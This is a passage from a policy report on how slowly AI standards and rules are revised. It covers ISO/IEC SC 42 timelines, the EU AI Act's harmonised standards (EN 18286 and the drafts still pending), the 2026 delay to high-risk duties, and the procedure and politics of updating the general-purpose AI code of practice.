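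SC 42 can also act sooner. In February 2024, ISO and IEC issued an amendment on climate action to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard under which companies seek certification in much the same way (ISO/IEC, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Requirements*, 2024). They could amend ISO/IEC 42001 before 2028 if, for example, its requirements turned out to miss something important about companies that run large teams of AI agents.

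A committee can also keep a standard useful without changing its text by putting new examples in supporting documents. At the Seoul meeting, SC 42 started preliminary work on guidelines for auditing ISO/IEC 42001 and approved a proposal for a handbook for small and medium-sized companies.

Anyone checking whether a standard is current should look at the date of the international text behind it. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 March 2026, 27 months after its publication, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2026). The European edition uses the 2023 text, though a buyer could easily take it for a new version.

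### How long drafting takes

The ballots account for only a small part of the delay. They take at least 8 weeks for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and 6 for the final draft, or about six months in total. On a 36-month schedule, the other 30 months go to writing the text, dealing with comments and preparing documents.

SC 42's decisions in Seoul suggest that three years is a common planning period. The committee set 36 months for the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 and for a similar amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems. It did the same for a technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems and for a technical report, a purely informative document, on visualising data quality. The specification and the report got as much time as the amendments even though they need fewer votes, so choosing one of these document types doesn't guarantee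 a quicker result.

SC 42 has set shorter schedules for some projects, allowing 24 months for a standard on evaluating natural language processing systems and 12 for a technical report collecting examples of people and machines working in teams. The report is easier to write because it contains no requirements. All these figures are targets, and the vocabulary amendment shows that a project can run ahead of schedule at one stage and fall behind later.

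Revisions can also start slowly. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* (2026) on 27 October 2025. In June 2026, it was still at the stage it had entered on registration.

There is less evidence on how often reviews end in simple confirmation. One likely example is ISO/IEC 17024, a standard for bodies that certify people's skills. Global ACI (2026), an international accreditation organisation, has published rules for moving from the standard's 2012 edition to the 2026 edition. Reviews are due at least every five years, so the 2012 text almost certainly passed at least one unchanged. One case can't establish how common this is, and a standard about certifying people may have had little reason to change.

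### The revision lag of a three-year project

The revision lag is twice the drafting time plus the wait, so three years of drafting and a five-year wait give a lag of 2 × 36 + 60 = 132 months. That is about 19 doublings of METR's time horizon if it doubles every seven months, and 33 if it doubles every four. Readers can infer little about actual models from numbers this large, so dates are more useful. If a standard with this lag had been replaced in December 2026, the evidence behind the old text would have dated from December 2015, before the transformer existed.

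The table applies the same calculation to other paths. It assumes three years from the start of a project to publication, as SC 42 did for its amendments.

| Path | Lag in months | Date of the evidence behind a text replaced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First review ends in confirmation for 12 years, then a revision | 276 | December 2003 |
| Revision starts after five years | 132 | December 2015 |
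| The same, with evidence accepted until the final text is ready | About 102 | June 2018 |
| Next revision starts a year before publication, at the enquiry stage | 60 | December 2021 |
| The same, with evidence accepted until the final text is ready | About 30 | June 2024 |

The last row shows roughly the best a committee can do with three-year projects. The committee has to start each revision before publishing the previous one and keep updating the draft until it submits the final text, 24 weeks before publication. Even then, the old text falls more than seven doublings behind at the current pace.

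### The case for a slow procedure

Some of the delay comes from the work of reaching agreement. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A committee's leaders have to hear such opposition and try to resolve it, though opponents have no veto. Without this step, a large developer with many experts in a working group could more easily get a test adopted that suited its own models.

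National voting gives a standard a standing that a document from a few companies would lack. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and its principles for developing them include transparency, openness and consensus. A government that could comment and vote on a standard is also more likely to accept it at home. Cutting the enquiry vote from 12 weeks to four weeks would save only two months of a three-year project, and small national bodies would have less time to consult their own experts.

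Certification is another reason to change standards rarely, because auditors have to learn each new edition and certified organisations have to adapt to it. Global ACI's transition document for ISO/IEC 17024 includes the date 31 March 2029 in its number, which suggests that the move to the 2026 edition may take up to about three years. If SC 42 issued a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 every 18 months and allowed three years for each transition, companies would never finish one before the next began, and customers would find it hard to know what a certificate meant.

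These arguments are strong for a management system standard, whose process requirements become outdated slowly, but much weaker for tests of what a model can do. A stable certificate based on a test that every new model passes could make a product look safer than it is.

SC 42's planned standard on evaluating natural language processing has to meet both needs. It is meant to define evaluation methods and give guidance on how to select, apply and interpret them. The committee could keep that guidance in the standard and put particular metrics in a technical specification or a PAS that it replaces separately. For documents that need frequent changes, ISO and IEC can also appoint a maintenance agency to update them continuously, without starting a full revision each time.

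## Revising a European harmonised standard

ISO and IEC can publish a new edition as soon as their members approve it. For a European harmonised standard, the European Commission must also request the work and later cite the result, and a new edition has no legal effect until it is cited. JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee for AI, has so far taken one AI Act standard through the whole procedure, which took 41 months from the Commission's request in May 2023 to citation in October 2026.

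### From request to citation

A revision starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission sets out what it needs and by when. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, governs the process. Member states vote on the request in a committee, and the standards organisations then have one month to accept or refuse it. For AI, the Commission must also consult the AI Board and the Advisory Forum.

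A JTC 21 working group then writes a committee draft. When the group considers it mature, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, usually for 12 weeks, in which national standards bodies collect comments in their countries and vote. The working group deals with the comments and prepares a final text. National bodies approve or reject that text in a formal vote, usually over eight weeks, and can no longer change its technical content. CEN-CENELEC has 34 national members, according to Euronews (2025). Once a standard passes, all of them must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, which ISO members do not have to do.

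A harmonised standard also has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The presumption of conformity covers only what is listed there, so anyone relying on a standard should read the annex first.

After a standard is published, the European Commission checks whether its substance accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission can also refuse to cite the standard, or cite it with a restriction, for example by stating that one clause gives no presumption of conformity.

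### Changing a standard that the Commission has cited

A citation covers one edition of a standard. If JTC 21 revises a cited standard, the new edition has to go through drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication and assessment, and the Commission has to cite it again. A new request may not be needed if the existing one still covers the subject. An amendment to part of the text also needs its own citation.

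The Commission makes these changes by amending its list of cited standards. For instance, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) changed the 2021 list for medical devices and dealt with neurosurgical implants, sterilisation, clinical investigations, small-bore connectors and several other subjects together. Grouping standards saves administrative work, but a standard that is ready early may have to wait for the others.

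The old edition keeps its legal effect until the Commission withdraws its citation. CEN and CENELEC normally remove an old edition from their catalogues when the new one comes out, but they cannot remove its citation, so providers who followed it in good faith keep their presumption of conformity. This protects companies from losing their legal position overnight through a private committee's vote. But between publication and citation of the new edition, a provider that switches to the better test gets no presumption from it, while a competitor that keeps using the outdated test does.

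When the Commission cites the new edition, it usually sets a later date for withdrawing the old citation, and providers can use either edition until then. For machinery standards, the Commission has often allowed about 18 months. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition of a cybersecurity standard in January 2029, and the Commission cites it in May 2029 and withdraws the old citation in November 2030. A provider could still rely on the old tests for a new product 22 months after the experts had replaced them.

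Objecting to a defective cited standard is quicker than revising it. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. After consulting experts, the Commission can keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. If every new model passed a test in a cited standard, the Commission could restrict the citation to end the presumption of conformity for that clause without waiting for a new edition. Providers would then have to justify their own methods until JTC 21 produced a better test.

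### Dated references and the James Elliott judgment

Standards often borrow definitions and methods from other standards. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", refers to one edition, while an undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989", refers to whichever edition is newest. The Commission expects dated references in the parts of a harmonised standard that support legal requirements. If a reference there were undated, an ISO/IEC committee could change what gives a presumption of conformity in the EU without the Commission assessing the change.

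Dated references can keep old material in force for a long time. If a cited standard takes its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and SC 42 publishes its amendment, the new definition of a foundation model will not apply under that standard until JTC 21 updates the reference and the Commission cites the updated version. A maintainer can limit the problem by putting background reading in notes or a bibliography, where references create no requirements and don't need a date.

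The Commission became more careful about harmonised standards after a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with stone from Irish Asphalt. Floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which can make it swell. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret EN 13242, the European standard for such stone. On 27 October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private organisation wrote it.

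If a standard is part of EU law, citing it is a legal act that the Commission may have to defend in court. In the following years, the Commission wrote more detailed requests, paid outside consultants to check drafts against the law, and began to cite standards through formal implementing decisions. As a result, industry groups have complained about long waits for citation. The AI Act inherits this system because, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, the EU modelled the Act on product safety law rather than on digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

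### The first round of AI Act standards

The Commission adopted its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025, but sources disagree about the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives August 2025 and adds that the standards bodies missed that date too. A JTC 21 presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Only one of the main standards was ready by August 2026.

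On 30 September 2025, the boards that supervise technical work at CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. This keeps experts working on the late drafts, but it also delays work on new subjects. A proposal for a European standard on AI agents, for example, might have had to wait.

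Two weeks later, at a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted an exceptional package intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments before the public enquiry.
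- If the result of an enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish the standard. JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

The second change saves months, but a standard could be published with faults that reviewers have already identified. If a national body warned during the enquiry that a test was obsolete, the test could still be published and cited, and correcting it would mean repeating the whole procedure. However, the promise to start the next version at once removes the idle years between editions that are common in international standards.

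EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to be completed. It sets requirements for how a provider of high-risk AI organises its development, documentation and controls, and supports Article 17 of the Act. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 wrote it because the AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act.

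The enquiry draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from October 2025. The catalogue entry for the finished standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the option to skip that vote was apparently not used for EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process therefore took about a year from enquiry draft to citation, including three months for the Commission's part, from adoption to citation.

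The presumption of conformity depends on the citation date, 14 October, which is easy to confuse with the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July and already called the text a harmonised standard, more than two months before the citation. The European Parliament's timeline lists the standard as published in October, which appears to refer to the citation.

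The wording of the Act leaves some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2, and the European Commission's 2025 request accordingly mentions Articles 9 to 15. Before EN 18286 was adopted, Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" give a presumption for Article 17. The July 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both sections, which supports the broader reading, but in a passage about future standards. A provider who wants to rely on EN 18286 should check the citing decision as well as Annex ZA.

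The table lists the main standards and their status at the latest official count. Their numbers and titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's national standards portal. The European Parliament's timeline confirms that all of them except EN 18286 were still in development on 21 October. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Main article of the Act | Status |
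|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft, not cited |
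| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, not cited |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | Draft, not cited |

The drafts are at different stages. DIN, the German standards body, published an edition of the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), in June 2026, which suggests that this text reached public enquiry around then. DIN now lists that edition as withdrawn, but national bodies routinely withdraw drafts when a later text is due to replace them, so this does not suggest that the project has failed. In early December 2026, a provider of high-risk AI can follow a cited standard for its quality management system, but not for its risk management, data, human oversight or cybersecurity. Because so much was still in draft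 in late October, CEN and CENELEC are very unlikely to have the full set available by the end of the year.

### How the 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The European Union said that late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that assess products, had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

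The amendment changed Article 113 of the Act to postpone the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, a delay of 12 months.

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to a summary on the Austrian Parliament's website. The final law instead uses fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU changes the law a second time. Linking the dates to the standards would have given anyone who wanted to postpone the duties a reason to slow down the drafting.

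The postponement also affects which systems are covered. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of which is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, systems already on the market before the new dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of older private-sector systems that may never have to meet the standards.

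A new paragraph in Article 40 also requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. A maker of medical devices with built-in AI could then follow one text instead of reconciling two. Under recital 21 of the amendment, these documents should build on harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act and, where relevant, under the product laws.

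This will help manufacturers but make later revisions harder. The joint documents have to wait for the AI standards they depend on, only one of which is finished. Once the joint documents exist, a change to the risk management standard would leave each of them referring to the old edition until its own committee had updated it and, if it was a harmonised standard, the Commission had cited it again.

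Gaps in the set of standards will also affect product manufacturers. Some EU product laws allow a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards to assess its own product without an outside body. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2, so one missing standard is enough to rule it out. If the Commission withdrew the citation of an outdated cybersecurity standard before a replacement was ready, the manufacturer could also lose the option for new assessments.

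### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

Article 41 sets two main conditions. First, the Commission's request must have failed, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline or because their standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, there must be no suitable cited standard, and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission must also consult the Advisory Forum, and a committee of member states votes on the text.

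For most high-risk requirements the first condition is already met, because CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The second is harder to meet, because the Commission can hardly argue that no citation is expected while drafts are moving through enquiry. The fallback is therefore easier to use when a project collapses than when it is repeatedly delayed by a few months, which is closer to what has happened. The 2026 amendment changed the dates of the duties but left Article 41 unchanged.

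Common specifications could be quicker to update than harmonised standards, because the Commission can amend them without a public enquiry at CEN and CENELEC, a formal vote or a separate citation. But the Commission would need people who could write and maintain them, and it would lose much of the expertise that companies now provide through the committees. Specifications written in a hurry might also need correcting sooner.

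The fallback is not currently available for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. Without a request, there can be no refusal or missed deadline, so the first condition cannot be met.

### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC attribute the delay mainly to the nature of the work. They told Euronews in April 2025 that the extra time would let the standards reflect the state of the art and would ensure consensus among European stakeholders. In their October 2025 update, they added that JTC 21 had drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, universities and non-governmental organisations.

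The timeline supports part of this explanation. JTC 21 had to start work from a request based on a draft of the Act, and the final text appeared 14 months later. The committee also took on more of the drafting itself. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Joint work might have reused more existing material, but the result would have needed approval from countries outside the EU and could have fitted the Act badly, as ISO/IEC 42001 did.

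The late law explains only part of the delay. The final Act came out in July 2024, but JTC 21 did not expect its first mature drafts to be ready for public consultation until the last quarter of 2025. The decision to stop new projects suggests that the boards thought the committee had taken on too many. Luxembourg's July 2026 list has 35 JTC 21 projects in development. Several, including a taxonomy of computer vision tasks and guidance on training staff in AI ethics, are much less urgent for providers than risk management or cybersecurity. A standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists was published in 2026, before the one on risk management.

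Critics disagree about what went wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act, arguing that it overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If Raposo is right, finishing the standards won't solve the problem, because standards can describe how to meet the Act's requirements but cannot lower them.

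Others are more concerned about who writes the standards and how openly. In late 2024 and early 2025, a complainant preparing a report on the process questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. The complainant later took the matter to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

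More openness need not slow the work down. For example, CEN and CENELEC could publish the enquiry comments they hold over to the next edition. Providers would then know which clauses were likely to change, and outsiders could check whether JTC 21 had dealt with the comments. The small drafting group is harder to reconcile with openness, because only a few people write the first full version of a text. Even if the working groups can comment afterwards, they have less influence over its structure than if they had written it.

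### What to expect from the second round

The second round should be faster than the first because the law now exists, JTC 21 will have a text to edit, and the Commission has shown that it can assess and cite a standard within three months. A full revision might take two years from the first draft to citation. The second year of that estimate is based on EN 18286, and a year of drafting before it seems reasonable if the committee changes only part of the text.

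However, the same experts would have to revise standards while still finishing the first round. At the pace of EN 18286, a draft needs about 12 months from enquiry to citation. Any draft that enters enquiry after early December 2026 would therefore miss the start of the duties on 2 December 2027, unless skipping the formal vote saves enough time. If the enquiry on the risk management standard began in June 2026, the Commission could cite that standard around the middle of 2027, which would leave providers about six months to apply it before the duties start.

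Suppose a standard has an enquiry draft from June 2026 and comes out in March 2027, and JTC 21 starts the next edition immediately. If the revision takes two years, the Commission cites the new edition in March 2029, when the evidence behind the old one is 33 months old. With an 18-month transition, providers can keep using the old edition until September 2030, when its evidence is 51 months old. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it doubles about 8 times in 33 months and about 13 times in 51.

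This schedule may be acceptable for a risk management standard, because most of its requirements should be process duties, which go out of date slowly. A cybersecurity standard that listed specific attacks would have much bigger problems on the same schedule, because attackers would have had four years of better models to find new ones. JTC 21 can still prevent some of this, since prEN 18282 is a draft. The committee could require providers to test against current attacks, and it could leave examples of those attacks out of the clauses listed in Annex ZA. The Commission would have to accept such open wording, and since the James Elliott judgment it has had good reason to prefer requirements that a court can interpret.

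The length of the first round is most discouraging for general-purpose AI models, whose capabilities change fastest. If the Commission issued a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. Until then, providers would have to rely mainly on the general-purpose AI code to show compliance.

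## Revising the general-purpose AI code

The code can change without the ballots and citations that slow down standards. The AI Office can reopen the text when it sees a need, and it can choose who redrafts it. But a new version has little legal value until the Commission finds it adequate and companies sign it. Drafting can also be slow, since the first version took most of a year to write.

### The rules in Article 56

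Only paragraph 8 of the European Union's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* deals directly with revision. It requires the AI Office, "as appropriate", to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, "in particular in light of emerging standards". The paragraph sets no date or procedure. It doesn't mention new model capabilities, although the AI Office can act on those too. The duty is also weak, because nobody has to produce a revised text.

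The evidence for a review should come from monitoring. Under paragraph 5, companies are expected to report regularly on what they have done under the code and with what results. Under paragraph 6, the Commission and the AI Board must regularly evaluate whether the code is achieving its objectives. Paragraph 4 suggests key performance indicators for measuring this, but the code has none. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the independent experts who chaired the work told readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The Commission accepted this for the time being in its opinion of 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. Without agreed indicators,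 the AI Office has to work out from company reports, incidents and test results whether a measure has stopped working.

The July 2026 amendment left paragraph 8 unchanged but rewrote paragraph 6. Under the EU's original text, the AI Office and the AI Board both assessed whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the Board assessed the 2025 code in separate documents, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The Commission now makes the assessment alone, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, so member states keep their influence over a revised code but have probably lost the power to stop it by withholding approval.

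Before the amendment, the Commission could also have given a code "general validity" across the Union, though nobody had settled what this meant. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, compared general validity to German labour law, under which the state can make a sectoral agreement binding on every company in the market. If that comparison was right, the Commission could have imposed an updated code on companies that refused to sign it. Under a narrower reading, based on EU data protection law, the code would have had effect throughout the Union without binding companies that had not signed. The Commission has been unable to do either since July 2026.

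Under paragraph 9, the Commission may also write "common rules" for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A committee of member states votes on these rules, which don't need the signatories' agreement. The date seems to apply only to the first condition, so the Commission could probably still use this power if it found in 2027 that the code had become inadequate. Its 2025 opinion doesn't rule out a later reassessment, though a provider might argue in court that the power lapsed in 2025.

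### The review due by July 2027

In its published answers on the code, the European Commission has committed the AI Office to a review at least every two years, an interval that isn't in Article 56. The Commission lists three possible reasons for a formal update: technological developments, changes in the risks, and experience with applying the Act. The AI Office may also propose a "streamlined process" for reviews and updates, but the answers don't describe one.

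The first review is due by 10 July 2027 if counted from the code's publication, or by 1 August 2027 if counted from the Commission's opinion. The AI Office has promised only a review, so it could conclude in July 2027 that some clauses need changing and only then start looking for drafters.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a start date, a consultation or a procedure for the review. Its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, still contained only the general promise. The Signatory Taskforce met on 17 July, but according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, it discussed how to implement specific measures in the existing text. The Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October, only interprets the current wording. The AI Office's November stocktaking of capabilities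 and incidents is the kind of evidence a review would need, but Uuk lists it among general updates to the Advisory Forum. The AI Office may be preparing a review internally.

The Commission expects models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply with the Act by 2 August 2027. This timing is awkward for providers, who will be bringing their oldest models into line with the 2025 code just as the AI Office decides whether to change it.

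### The first drafting round

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The table shows how long each stage took after that.

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Call for participants, public consultation opens | 30 July 2024 | – |
| Consultation closes | 18 September 2024 | 50 |
| Opening plenary | 30 September 2024 | 12 |
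| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 121 |
| Commission's opinion | 1 August 2025 | 22 |

The process took just over a year, including a little more than nine months between the opening plenary and publication. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, so the drafters finished about ten weeks late.

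Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a figure of over 1,000 stakeholders in July 2025, and the Commission's later figure of more than 1,400 probably includes people who joined during the process. The consultation drew 427 responses. The Commission also counts 40 workshops, about one a week between the opening plenary and publication. The AI Office did not pay the thirteen experts for their work, and each would have had more than 120 written submissions to read if they had divided the 1,600 equally.

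The drafters produced the first two drafts within 80 days of the opening plenary, and the second, at 66 pages, was almost twice as long as the first. They spent the remaining 203 days turning it into a legally sound text that companies would sign. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025, but the chairs wanted more time to reflect the feedback and make the text legally robust. When the third draft appeared in March, the chairs wrote that it still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The European Commission then took written comments for 19 days, and the final code was published 102 days after the comment period closed.

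To publish a new code by 10 July 2027 at the pace of the first round, the AI Office would have had to hold an opening plenary by 30 September 2026. The September date has passed without an announcement, so meeting the July date would require a shorter procedure.

If the AI Office instead holds its opening plenary on 10 July 2027 and the work again takes nine months, the new code will appear in April 2028. The evidence behind the old code will then be 42 months old, or 10.5 doublings at the current pace, counting from the opening plenary of 2024. Drafters took in evidence after that plenary, but the gap is still more than 36 months, or about nine doublings, counting from the end of written comments on the third draft.

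### What a revision would involve

Article 56 doesn't require three drafts, plenaries or a minimum consultation period. Judging by the 2025 code and the Commission's answers, a revision would need these steps:

1. The AI Office decides which parts of the code to reopen and publishes its reasons.
2. It appoints drafters and invites providers to take part. It may also invite national authorities, and civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work.
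3. The drafters publish at least one draft, take comments and complete the text.
4. The AI Board gives its opinion, and the Commission assesses the new version and publishes the result.
5. The AI Office invites companies to sign, and a senior executive signs for each company that agrees.
6. Signatories put the changes into practice, ideally by a date that the AI Office has set in advance.

How fast the AI Office can revise the code probably depends most on which parts it reopens. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recommended separate modules on intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, partly so that the AI Office could update one without reopening the others. The final code largely works this way, because companies can sign its chapters separately. The AI Office could therefore revise the Safety and Security chapter without making rightsholders and AI companies repeat their argument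 about copyright.

A revision limited to test methods could be narrower still. If the first draft took 45 days and the second 35, as in 2024, and the Commission's assessment took 22 days, as in 2025, the whole process would take 102 days, or less than four months. This estimate is optimistic, because the second draft of the 2025 code was far from ready to sign. But companies and the Commission would have much less to disagree about in a change to one appendix than they did in a whole new code.

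The drafters are harder to replace than the procedure. The Act has no rules on who writes a code, and the thirteen experts worked unpaid alongside other jobs. For regular updates, the AI Office would need either experts willing to return every year or staff able to write the text. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the 2026 amendment includes a new commitment to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. If Commission staff wrote the code, outsiders might see less difference between it and the Commission's own guidance.

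Signing a code can be quick. For the June 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission asked companies to return their forms by 27 July to be on the first published list, though they could still sign later. Putting commitments into practice takes longer. In 2025 the AI Office promised not to treat signatories of the general-purpose AI code as having broken it if they didn't implement everything immediately, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might need time. That leniency ended in August 2026, so a revised code would need its own transition period.

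### When signatories refuse an update

The form that companies signed in 2025 commits them to the version of the code published on 10 July that year, so later versions don't bind them. Suppose the AI Office publishes a new safety chapter in 2028 that requires much longer tests of AI agents. One provider signs it, another keeps to the 2025 chapter, and a third, like Meta today, has signed neither. The AI Office would then receive Model Reports based on two different sets of tests and would have to judge the third provider by some other means. The Commission doesn't explain in its published answers how long a signature on the old version would still count.

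A signatory can also leave altogether. Twenty-six companies signed at first, but the Commission's list had 21 names in September 2026. Withdrawals, mergers or a change in how the Commission compiles the list could explain the difference.

The AI Office's best response to a split would probably be to reassess the old version. If the Commission found that the 2025 chapter no longer covered Article 55 because its methods had fallen behind the state of the art, companies still using it would have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission could announce the cut-off date a year in advance, much as it does when it withdraws the citation of an old standard. Article 56 neither provides for nor forbids such a transition.

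Even without a new assessment, the AI Office could make refusal inconvenient by asking companies that had not signed to compare their own measures with the updated code, and by sending them more requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

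Refusing an update would not itself break the law. The AI Office would have to show that the company's testing fell short of the Act, for example because its evaluations did not reflect the state of the art. If it succeeded, the Commission could impose a fine. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and notes that the Commission considers a company's commitments under a code when setting the amount. The threat of a fine is credible against one company, but if five large developers refused the same update, the AI Office would have to build five separate cases and might find it easier to change the text.

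Common rules would avoid that problem because they don't depend on signatures. But the Commission would first have to declare the code inadequate, which would also affect companies that had followed it. It would then have to write the rules itself and have a committee of member states approve them. The power is probably more useful as a threat, since most companies would rather negotiate a code than receive rules they had little part in writing.

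### The case for needing consent

Companies can refuse to sign the code, which gives them influence over its text. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported, the day before the code's publication in July 2025, that a cross-party group of lawmakers had complained about last-minute changes. They said the drafters had removed public transparency measures and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. The third draft had 18 commitments and the final code has 12, but that drop alone doesn't prove the lawmakers right, because drafters can merge commitments without weakening them. After publication, leading members of the Parliament were more positive and described the code as a compromise that kept the core protections.

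There is still a good argument for asking companies to agree. Developers know how their models work and which tests they can run before a release. If a drafter required a test that took six months, or one that a model could easily recognise as a test, the developers' engineers would probably be the first to notice the problem. Companies also have less excuse for applying a method badly if they have agreed to it.

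The code has an advantage over standards because a company that dislikes a change can only refuse it for itself, whereas a large enough minority on a standards committee can defeat a draft for everyone. The code's chairs did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules over participants' objections. An update can therefore go ahead without one or two important companies if enough of the others sign.

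Companies have little reason to object when an update makes a test harder only because models now pass the old one easily, but much more when it would delay a release or let outsiders see information they want to keep secret. The AI Office could publish these two kinds of change separately, so that a dispute about secrecy would not hold up a better test.

The need for companies to sign the code protects them better than it protects the public, because civil society groups can comment on a draft but have no signature to withhold. The AI Office could partly offset this by publishing its reasons whenever it weakens a measure between the last draft and the final text. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had shown that a test was unworkable or had merely threatened not to sign.

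### The disinformation code as a precedent

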